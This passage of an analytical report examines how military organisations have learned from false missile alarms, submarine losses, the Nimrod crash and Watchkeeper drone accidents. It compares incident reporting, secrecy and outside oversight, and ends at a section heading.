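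Brown assured Carter that a recurrence was impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data entered the system as real twice on March 5 and 6, 1980. In the first case, a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as a real one. In the second, an operator in Australia followed a wrong instruction and set a switch incorrectly. NORAD had told everyone about the second test 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so they recognized the error at once. No forces reacted to either event.

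The more lasting repair was a separate test site in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had recognized the danger before the alarm and asked for a separate test computer, but had not received the money. After the alarm, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months.

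The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote in a top secret memo that such alarms were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

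### A 46-cent chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by sending them a constant stream of messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the false attacks that appeared on the screens:

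| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 2,020 missiles | None | 9,000 |
| June 3 | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | None |
| June 6 | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

A fault that writes only twos does not explain the 9,000 or the 6.

The first alarm lasted six seconds. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody took any other action. The second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the false warnings NORAD was sending.

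Every command post soon concluded that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still convened a conference of more senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

NORAD then installed software to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error returned on June 6, and the software did not catch it. By then the command posts had agreed to keep a telephone line open so that officers could overrule a false display, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. SAC's crews still started their engines again.

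Besides dealing with the chip, NORAD eventually removed the spaces for numbers of missiles from its line-check message, so that a corrupted message could not look like an attack. It also added a program that compared outgoing messages with the original data, and a display of what it was sending to other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

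### What outsiders added

Brown told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but should make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". But the press already had the story, and the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. They produced a classified report and a public one, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

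Most of the repairs the senators listed were NORAD's own work, and many were already complete. Their main contribution was describing weaknesses that had lasted longer than any single fault. They found that four Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system, and that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of false data caused by computer or communications failures. NORAD's spokesmen thought such incidents happened two or three times a year. The Navy likewise kept no record of the wrong arresting-gear settings that carrier crews caught in time.

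The outside inquiries disagreed about federal purchasing rules. Hart and Goldwater thought the rules kept NORAD's computers out of date and wanted an exemption. GAO found no connection between the rules and the failures, which it attributed to lax procedures and too few software checks of outgoing messages. It traced the system's wider troubles to scattered management and an order from the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force to use standard computers that did not suit NORAD's work. GAO had criticized those computers in 1978. It noted that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the November alarm.

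NORAD's engineers could find a bad chip without help, but they were in a poor position to tell the Joint Chiefs that the Chiefs had ordered the wrong computers. The Air Force's inspector general eventually criticized the program in September 1980, reaffirming what GAO had found two years earlier. Outside pressure also had limits. In 1985 GAO found that false events were continuing and found no evidence that anyone had submitted the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended.

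### The officer who doubted the computer

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command center near Moscow, told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were aligned at the time of the warning. They think high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. This explanation is reconstructed from orbits and geometry, but it fits the fact that the Soviet Union apparently then stationed another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

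The account of Petrov's decision comes mostly from Petrov. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest" and that he considered the odds of a real attack about even. He was suspicious because the alarm had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly, and because radar operators saw no missiles. He also believed that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence in the first minutes, since the radars could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before impact.

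Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, and several levels of command stood between Petrov's center and any order to launch. The BBC's claim that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had confirmed the attack is therefore doubtful. But Petrov could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning.

The account of Petrov's treatment afterwards also rests on his word. He said he received an official reprimand a few days later for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) supports part of this, reporting that the system entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. That gives his superiors a motive to blame him but does not prove they acted on it,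 and he may have kept a poor log. A semi-official Russian history mentions a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer, so Petrov was probably not the only person who got into trouble.

Still, giving Petrov a medal would have required explaining what he had been right about. His judgment exposed a failure by people who outranked him, whereas the seaman honored on the Carl Vinson had embarrassed no one senior. Petrov kept silent for ten years and later said he had thought the failure shameful for the Soviet army. His awards came from abroad, after the Soviet Union collapsed. If his account is right, the Soviet military learned how to improve its satellites but also taught its officers that contradicting the computer would hurt their careers.

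### Redundancy or luck

Brown concluded in 1979 that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater took the same view of the false warnings in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and had done nothing irrevocable. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* goes further, arguing that warning systems reassured leaders in four nuclear crises that no attack was under way. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, which defends land-based missiles, uses the senators' findings to deny that false warnings nearly caused a war.

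The November 1979 alarm is good evidence for this side. The simulated attack was realistic enough to deceive NORAD's staff at first, but they used direct sensor data to identify it as false within about a minute. Nobody at Moorestown did anything comparable in 1962. SAC's precautions in 1980 also support this side because they were reversible, since starting a bomber's engines did not commit it to an attack.

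Sagan replies that the same errors could have had worse results in other circumstances, such as a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also objects that officials blamed a cheap chip and a careless operator for weaknesses in the design of the whole system. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas similarly argues that luck helped prevent disaster and that secrecy hides how much it helped.

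The events of June 1980 give this argument some support. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers disbelieved the warnings because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Only the sensor check was part of the system's design, while the other two clues depended on how the chip happened to fail.

The sensors might also have shown something. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. In the first half of that year, officers held 69 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Suppose that these came at random and that each left officers uncertain for ten minutes. The chance that one would overlap with the 32-minute alarm of June 3 is then

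69 × (32 + 10) / (182 × 24 × 60) ≈ 1%.

The risk from a single false alarm is small, but a crisis would raise it because both sides would move forces and improvise new procedures. The 1962 false warning occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, when a satellite appeared while a test tape was running. Frequent false alarms could also lead officers to ignore a real attack, which worried Brown.

Declassified records show that the "wrong tape" story was misleading, and they revealed the six-second alarm of May 1980. When the National Security Archive published Brown's June memo in 2012, Pentagon reviewers had blacked out much of it. A fuller version contains a chronology close to the one the senators had made public in 1980, and Brown's admission that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. The admission was embarrassing, but it is hard to see how it could have helped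 an enemy decades later.

Carter Library records in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describe another alarm, on October 3, 1979. A radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched off Oregon. Duty officers considered starting a conference call that included the secretary of defense. William Odom, a White House military aide, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that they technically should have done so.

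Other details of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms remain uncertain. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recalled that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. that November to report about 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Kimball dates the call to June 3, 1980, which fits the hour better, since the November alarm came in the morning and the June one at about 2:26 a.m. But Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit November, so he may have merged the two events.

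Further releases, including the full report of NORAD's review board, could resolve some of these questions. They cannot show how often the equipment sent false warnings before June 1980, because nobody kept count.

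## US Navy submarines after the loss of the Thresher

Unlike NORAD before 1980, Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the US Navy's nuclear reactors, keeps records of even minor faults. By 1991 it had about 12,000 incident reports from nine land-based test reactors alone, including some about blown fuses. The highly secretive nuclear submarine force offers the strongest evidence that an armed service can learn from small failures without telling the public about them. Most of that evidence comes from Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, a program meant to keep submarines from flooding.

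### The loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians.

The exact cause of the Thresher's loss is unknown. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. At least one joint in the seawater piping probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Compressed air should then have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

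The shipyard had found bad joints in Thresher before she was lost. She had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the yard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 20 joints, or 14 percent, were substandard. If the untested joints were similar, she went to sea with about 400 bad ones. Secrecy had not hidden the problem from the yard, and the condition placed on the tests suggests that the schedule mattered more than secrecy.

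### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. In June 1963 it created SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow program to keep water out of a submarine and to get her back to the surface if water comes in. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

Engineers draw a boundary around the structures and parts that keep the submarine watertight and let it recover from flooding. For work inside the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning signed records of the materials, welds and tests. It will not certify work without these records, even if the welder was skilled. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair must document the job and sign for it, and the Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine.

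The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, cannot waive a requirement. Engineers in a separate technical office make that decision, and a safety office audits the work. When a submarine finishes construction or a major overhaul, representatives of all three meet to review the evidence, and any of them can stop the certification. A test result like Thresher's should keep a submarine in port today.

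### Sixteen losses before, one after

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine was lost in the program's first 50 years.

The Navy gives two reasons for not counting Scorpion as a failure of the SUBSAFE program. The submarine had not been certified, and Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause the program would not have prevented. The first reason is sound for judging whether certification works. The second is weaker, because experts still dispute what sank Scorpion. The loss should still count in judging how well the Navy protected its crews, because Scorpion was at sea without certification five years after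 Thresher sank.

The Navy also applies its second reason only to the later period. The sixteen earlier losses include USS Cochino, which sank in 1949 after a battery fire, and USS Stickleback, which sank in 1958 after a collision with another warship. SUBSAFE would probably not have saved either submarine.

The loss rate had fallen well before 1963, too. Thirteen of the sixteen submarines sank before the end of 1944. Between then and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only Cochino and Stickleback, or two in about 18 years. Thresher herself does not belong in the comparison, because the Navy started the program in response to her loss. At two losses in 18 years, one would expect about 5.5 in the next fifty, and the chance of seeing no more than one is

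e^(−5.5) × (1 + 5.5) ≈ 3%.

The improvement is therefore probably real, but smaller than sixteen to one. Some of it must come from changes in the fleet and its equipment unrelated to SUBSAFE.

The Navy's actions in the mid-1980s may be better evidence of learning. In 1984, with no submarine lost for sixteen years, the command responsible for the Navy's ships ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE. Audits found discrepancies, and several certified components had failed. A panel of senior submarine experts then concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they were beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The review was already under way when the Challenger disaster in January 1986 made it more urgent. The Navy had recognized from minor faults that a safety program was decaying, without losing another submarine, which NASA had failed to do with its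 eroded O-rings.

The Navy also uses annual training to counter complacency. Staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while an instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. Research by Tinsley and colleagues suggests that such reminders of vulnerability keep people cautious.

### Reporting blown fuses to an admiral

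Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and directed it for almost 34 years. The office controls the Navy's reactors from design to disposal and trains everyone who operates them. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order to preserve this arrangement, and Congress later wrote the order into law. Bowman (2003), then the director, testified in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the director serves for eight years, is a four-star admiral, and has authority in both the Navy and the Energy Department. Naval Reactors has both the designs and the incident reports, whereas Sandia's engineers had to ask the armed services for accident records.

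NASA (2003) studied the reporting system, which requires ships and training sites to report departures from normal operation, including unexpected behaviour by equipment or people and some administrative mistakes. In each report, they describe the event and propose a way to prevent a recurrence. Engineers at headquarters review the proposal, the director gets a copy, and other organizations in the program receive the report so they can act before the same thing happens to them.

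The effort put into reviewing a problem depends on how serious it is. For the worst events, the ship's captain must send a written report directly to the director. A near-miss usually gets a formal management review, and headquarters also reviews some of these. Crews analyze many smaller problems themselves, and visiting examiners later check the quality of those analyses. GAO read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the land-based reactors and found that most concerned insignificant events, such as loose wires and procedural slips in training, and that the program had reviewed them thoroughly.

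After an event, the people involved meet quickly to establish what happened, and the rules require them not to assign blame. But Naval Reactors does not offer the immunity that civil pilots get. Rickover believed that unless you could point to the person at fault when something went wrong, nobody had really been responsible.

The program seems to get reports mainly by making concealment risky. The director hears about the same ship or site from several people. Captains write to him every quarter, and every month while their ships are in maintenance. The heads of his field offices and the contractors report every two weeks. A captain who leaves out a problem may find that the director has read about it in somebody else's letter. Before an inspection, shipyards must list their own weaknesses, and inspectors criticize them for any problem they missed. A manager therefore looks worse for overlooking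 a fault than for reporting it, which reverses the usual incentive. This approach probably works less well for a mistake that only one person knows about.

Headquarters staff wear civilian clothes because people might otherwise defer to rank and stay silent. A junior officer who knows metallurgy can argue with a captain who doesn't. When engineers cannot agree, they put the dissent in writing and the director settles it.

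Long tenure makes it harder to leave a problem for a successor. A director with an eight-year term is likely to still be in office when a postponed repair goes wrong, and Naval Reactors expects its engineers to answer for their decisions throughout their careers. Tenure also preserves knowledge. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told senators that the program had recently refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines after nearly 15 years without refuelling that class, using reactor cores that had been in storage for decades.

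### The comparison with NASA

NASA had begun studying the Navy's two programs in August 2002. In January 2003, 40 Navy staff spent a week at Kennedy Space Center learning how NASA prepared the shuttle for launch. On February 1 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) judged NASA against the Navy's programs. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. NASA had a database of lessons learned, but managers could choose whether to use it. Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident since 1996, but the board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

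The board concluded that NASA should give authority over technical requirements to engineers who were independent of program managers. SUBSAFE fits this advice well. Naval Reactors fits it less well, because its project officers and technical heads all report to the same director. NASA's own study found that in this respect Naval Reactors was more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE, so separation can't be the whole explanation. Both Navy programs set requirements that people can meet and rarely allow exceptions, whereas NASA often set goals that it expected some designs to miss and then signed waivers.

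Naval Reactors also had an easier machine to manage than NASA did. Its reactors have large safety margins and give operators time to respond, while a failure on the shuttle could quickly become a catastrophe. Perrow could accept the Navy's record without changing his theory, since the engineers had made the reactors less tightly coupled. Naval Reactors had far more experience to learn from as well, with over 5,400 reactor-years of operation compared with about three years in orbit for the shuttles.

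### Cheating, false steel tests and an underwater mountain

In 2014 a sailor at the Navy's nuclear training site near Charleston, South Carolina, where people learn to run reactors, reported that someone had offered him the answers to a qualification exam. The Navy found that cheating had gone on there since at least 2007 and expelled at least 34 sailors. Constant inspection is supposed to be the nuclear program's great strength, yet the cheating continued until one person refused to take part.

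The steel case is worse for SUBSAFE. Elaine Thomas, the chief metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted in 2021 that she had falsified strength and toughness tests on castings for submarine hulls. Prosecutors counted at least 240 batches between 1985 and 2017, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. SUBSAFE certifies parts from signed records, which makes it vulnerable to forgery. Decades of audits missed the fraud before a colleague noticed the altered records. Prosecutors did not allege that any submarine had failed as a result. But the Navy had counted those submarines as successes without knowing how strong some of their steel was, so part of SUBSAFE's clean record consists of unrecognized near-misses.

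On October 2, 2021, USS Connecticut hit an underwater mountain in the South China Sea, injuring 11 sailors. A Navy investigation blamed poor navigation planning and risk management, and called the accident preventable. The Navy had been warned in 2005, when USS San Francisco struck an underwater mountain near Guam, killing one sailor. That crew had been using a chart that did not show the mountain, although other charts aboard marked a hazard nearby. Neither SUBSAFE nor Naval Reactors covers navigation, and both submarines surfaced and reached port. The groundings therefore aren't evidence that either program failed, but they suggest that the submarine force learns much better inside those programs than outside them.

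The wider Navy is even less consistent. According to Naval Safety Command, reports of minor hazards can go unaddressed for years because there is too little money to repair buildings and other facilities.

### How much outsiders can check

Most of the evidence for the programs' success comes from the programs themselves. Three members of Naval Reactors' staff wrote its latest safety report, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit 2026), and its director approved it. Navy representatives helped write and verify the descriptions of their own programs in NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) and its 2003 sequel. DNFSB (2003), the independent board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants, based its praise of Naval Reactors on those NASA studies and the program's annual reports, so its endorsement is not fully independent of the earlier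 ones.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, reviews new naval reactor designs, including the classified safety analyses. In the early 1990s, GAO spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and land-based reactors, with full access to people and records, and found no significant deficiencies. The GAO review is good evidence, but it is over thirty years old and does not cover ships at sea. The Navy kept most of the Thresher inquiry closed for decades. It began releasing large numbers of documents in 2020, after James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them.

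The public can be fairly confident about the absence of disasters, because the Navy could not hide a missing submarine for long and would have difficulty concealing a large release of radioactivity in a busy port. But nobody outside the Navy can tell how many near-misses go unreported, or how often a lesson fails to reach another ship.

### Why software is harder

Naval Reactors can circulate its reports because the people who need them form a small community already cleared to read them. In 2003 the program had 82 warships, two laboratories and 30 to 35 critical suppliers. Another secret program could clear its own people in the same way. It would be harder to give one office control over software that several companies write and several services use. The Osprey's program office, for example, had no authority over the services' crews and mechanics.

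Of these conditions, rapidly updated software most clearly lacks a stable design. Naval Reactors avoids changing equipment or procedures unless the benefit is clear. By 2003 it had developed 27 plant designs, with an average of 200 reactor-years of experience each, and a lesson from one ship could remain useful on others for decades. If a force updated the software on 100 uncrewed vehicles every month, each version would collect only about eight vehicle-years of experience before the next one replaced it.

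This comparison is somewhat unfair to software. Much of the code survives an update, the vehicles can record faults without anyone volunteering a report, and one correction can reach the whole fleet overnight. The Navy has also adapted SUBSAFE to computerized steering on newer submarines. But when a shipyard replaces a valve, it can identify the affected system and test it again. When engineers retrain software that learns from data, its behaviour may change in situations they did not mean to affect, so tests of the old version don't show that the new one is safe. They would need to repeat many of the tests for every update or update less often, and updating less often could be dangerous in a war if the enemy changes tactics every week.

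## Britain after the Nimrod crash

American submariners share their lessons almost entirely among people with clearances. But Britain's armed forces publish many of their accident investigations, including causes and recommendations that the American services would keep privileged. Britain developed much of the safety system behind those reports in response to a fire aboard a Nimrod aircraft.

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, took on fuel from a tanker and turned toward its patrol area over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew got warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned toward Kandahar and sent a mayday call, but the aircraft exploded. All 14 people aboard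 died. It was Britain's largest loss of military life in a single incident since the Falklands War.

### A burst duct and a safety case

Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling and reached a pipe hot enough to ignite it. Three design changes made this possible, according to the official review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The original manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another duct, for a cooling system, in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. This is the kind of interaction Perrow described, although the changes that produced it were made over about two decades.

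The RAF had a warning in November 2004, when a post-flight check revealed that part of the cooling system's duct had burst on another Nimrod, XV227. A unit inquiry blamed corrosion and recommended new ducts for the whole fleet, according to a minister's answer to Parliament that Da4orce copied to a pilots' forum in *Nimrod Information*. The inquiry also found that the RAF had no maintenance policy for the duct and that no sensor would warn a crew of a leak. The same was true of the older duct where it crossed the bomb bay. An extract that Tappers Dad posted in *Nimrod Information* includes a warning that parts of ageing aircraft that nobody had been inspecting could fail.

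The unit reported the burst duct well and proposed a sensible repair. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the people responsible for the fleet treated earlier incidents as one-offs and did not consider what the burst duct implied for other Nimrods. The official review judged that a burst duct was much less likely than an overflow or an ordinary fuel leak to have started the fire on XV230, so new ducts alone would probably not have saved the aircraft. Someone also needed to ask what else could go wrong near the hot pipes.

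A safety case is a document that identifies an aircraft's hazards and argues that the operator has reduced them to an acceptable level. BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, admitted at the inquest that the team had made a mistake in assessing the hazard, according to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The team had sorted the hazards into categories at a meeting in August 2004. The duct on XV227 burst three months later, but nobody revisited the assessment.

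Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, thought the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case were careless because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than thirty years was safe anyway. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes him calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". QinetiQ, an independent adviser, had not insisted that the hazards be properly resolved.

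The RAF had also become less able to notice patterns. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry cut budgets, merged organizations and moved work to industry after a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had raised concerns in 1998. Reports of fuel leaks and duct failures existed, but nobody entitled to read them analyzed them for trends, so classification does not seem to have been the obstacle.

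### A just culture that named names

An RAF board of inquiry investigated the crash first. The defence secretary, Des Browne, then ordered a wider review because he thought the families deserved a fuller history than the board could provide, according to *Military fatalities and the bereaved*, part of the official inquiry into the Iraq War. Haddon-Cave spent about 20 months on the review and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he recommended a new safety culture.

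Haddon-Cave adopted four elements of a good safety culture from the psychologist James Reason: people report errors, the organization treats them justly, it learns from what they report, and it adapts. He added a fifth, a questioning culture, and listed all five in a later speech, Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The addition fits the Nimrod case well. Engineers had reported the burst duct on XV227, and there is no sign that they feared punishment, but curiosity about what the burst meant was missing.

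Haddon-Cave's own report tested the limits of a just culture by naming the people and companies he held responsible. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, took this as proof of the report's independence. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied attitudes in the RAF in the 18 months after publication and again in 2016. In the early period they found fear of litigation and aversion to risk, along with a "can-do" attitude and rule-breaking that had come to seem normal. The study doesn't show that the naming caused the fear. Haddon-Cave had criticized people for approving poor safety work, not for reporting faults, but an engineer reading the headlines could easily have missed the distinction.

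### Thirteen thousand reports a year

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers land, sea, fire and other areas of safety and has an accident investigation branch.

The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1410 Issue 12* requires military aviation units to report every air safety occurrence and record what they did about it. The reports go into a shared database, the Air Safety Information Management System. People can file anonymously, and a separate confidential scheme takes reports that fall outside routine reporting. In principle, an analyst can now search one place for a fault across a whole fleet, which nobody could do in 2004 for burst ducts on the Nimrod.

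The Ministry of Defence (2019) disclosed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that units had filed 11,899 reports in 2013 and 13,206 in 2014. The total then stayed between 12,791 and 13,374 a year through 2018. The reports included near-misses, and most concerned minor injuries or events. Without flying hours, the totals cannot show whether people became more willing to report. But the number of reports did not fall much during these years, when the ministry published several accident inquiries. This is weak evidence against the American services' fear that publishing findings would discourage people from speaking up.

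The Ministry of Defence training document *Air Accident Error Prediction* shows 10 serious incidents, 30 reportable occurrences and 600 observed hazards for every fatal accident. At that ratio, 13,000 reports a year would imply about 20 fatal accidents. British military aviation has far fewer, so the ratio is useful only as a reminder to look at small events.

The quality of the reports was a bigger problem than their number. In the year to March 2016, only 27 percent recorded why the event had happened. An upgrade to the reporting system that April required investigators to enter their findings, and the share rose to 93 percent, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *The evolution of incident reporting, from pure statistics to nuanced insight* (2018). But a quarter of the causal factors they entered were "Cause Undetermined". The regulator acknowledged that it could not claim a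 good corporate memory on that basis.

### What the safety authority admits

The Defence Safety Authority's latest annual report gives no total for air safety reports, so outsiders cannot easily extend the series of totals. The Authority's *Annual Assurance Report April 2023 to March 2024* (2024) praised the RAF's "very mature safety reporting culture" and cited the large number of reports as evidence. The same report described inspectors' concerns that personnel did not trust the RAF's just culture and felt under pressure to take more risks, which might explain why some would stay quiet. Both can be true if people report technical faults freely but withhold events in which someone broke a rule.

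The authority could show under-reporting where it had another record for comparison. Units reported fewer suspected heat and cold injuries to the safety systems than doctors entered in medical records. The authority also found that the Navy under-reported leaks of refrigerant gas. Most near-misses in the air have no similar independent record.

MySafety was meant to be a common reporting system for all the services, but by March 2024 only the Army and Strategic Command had fully adopted it, because other commands wanted proof that it worked as well as their own systems. The authority complained that the ministry could not track lessons it had already identified. Two years later, the authority credited MySafety with markedly better reporting of environmental incidents and near-misses in the Navy.

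A review of 17 published inquiries, described in Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2024* (2025), found that missed chances to learn from earlier events were among the commoner contributing factors. Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint about the Nimrod. The number of recommendations still open gives some idea of how slowly lessons turn into changes:

| Year to March | Report dated | Published | Recommendations open at year end |
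|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | September 2023 | Still unpublished when the next report was written | 268 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | 543 |
| 2025 | June 2025 | September 2025 | 490, later given as 467 |
| 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 | 394 |

The backlog shrank in the year to March 2026 mainly because investigators added fewer recommendations, 51 compared with 193 the year before. Units also closed fewer, 124 compared with 206, so the fall is less encouraging than it looks. The figures for the year to March 2025 don't add up, since 543 plus 193 minus 206 is 530, not 490. The authority may have removed duplicates or corrected old entries, but it does not explain the difference in its report.

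### Five Watchkeeper crashes

The Watchkeeper, an Army surveillance drone built by the French company Thales, was a hard test for this system. Its ground crew gave instructions to a flight computer instead of steering by hand, so investigators had to establish both what the computer had done and what the crew thought it was doing. Five of the 54 aircraft Britain bought crashed in under four years.

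The first two Watchkeeper drone crashes happened during landing, at West Wales Airport in October 2014 and at Boscombe Down in November 2015. Both times, the flight computer wrongly registered a touchdown and lowered the nose while the aircraft was still in the air. The crews had selected an override so that doubtful sensor readings would not make the computer abandon the landing, apparently without understanding how much protection against a false touchdown this removed. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability 'not true'* reports that, after the second crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority rejected the Army's and Thales's description of the drone as "all-weather".

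Two more Watchkeeper drones fell into the sea off Wales in February and March 2017. Janes reported that the inquiries found weaknesses in the flight-control system and in the drone's ability to operate in the cold. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who had headed the safety authority, criticized Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also thought they had made too little use of simulation and recorded data, and had left crews to deal with too much complexity.

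In June 2018 a Watchkeeper landed near Aberporth, but the computer failed to register the touchdown and started a climb for another attempt. The crew saw the aircraft running onto the grass and cut the engine, believing it was still on the ground. It had already taken off again, and it glided over a road and hit a tree. The software's error was the opposite of the one in 2014 and 2015, but the computer was again wrong about whether the aircraft was on the ground, and the crew again misunderstood what it would do next.

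The panel on the March 2017 crash looked for significant similarities to the 2014 and 2015 accidents, as instructed, but it was also ordered "not to further investigate known issues" (Defence Safety Authority, 2019). This restriction avoids duplicated work if someone has fixed the known issues, but if nobody has, the reason may be the most important thing a panel could find out.

The ministry published its reports on two Watchkeeper drone crashes too late to help outsiders prevent the next crash. Its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) appeared 22 months after the 2014 crash and nine months after the next one, at Boscombe Down. Its *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019) appeared two years after the March 2017 crash and ten months after the next one, near Aberporth. Army crews and Thales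 may have received the lessons earlier, since the safety authority sometimes issues urgent advice before an inquiry ends, but other operators of automated aircraft had to wait for publication.

The ministry was also slow to admit the 2017 crashes. According to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017), an admiral's chance remark made them public that September, and a report on the ministry's safety oversight then revealed the dates. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released information about the 2018 crash, with parts withheld, four weeks after a member of the public asked for it.

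Many of the units acquiring small drones have little experience of aviation rules, and the services are accepting some new equipment that does not comply with the law, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026). Units that don't regard their drones as aircraft may not think to report near-misses.

### A regulator inside the ministry

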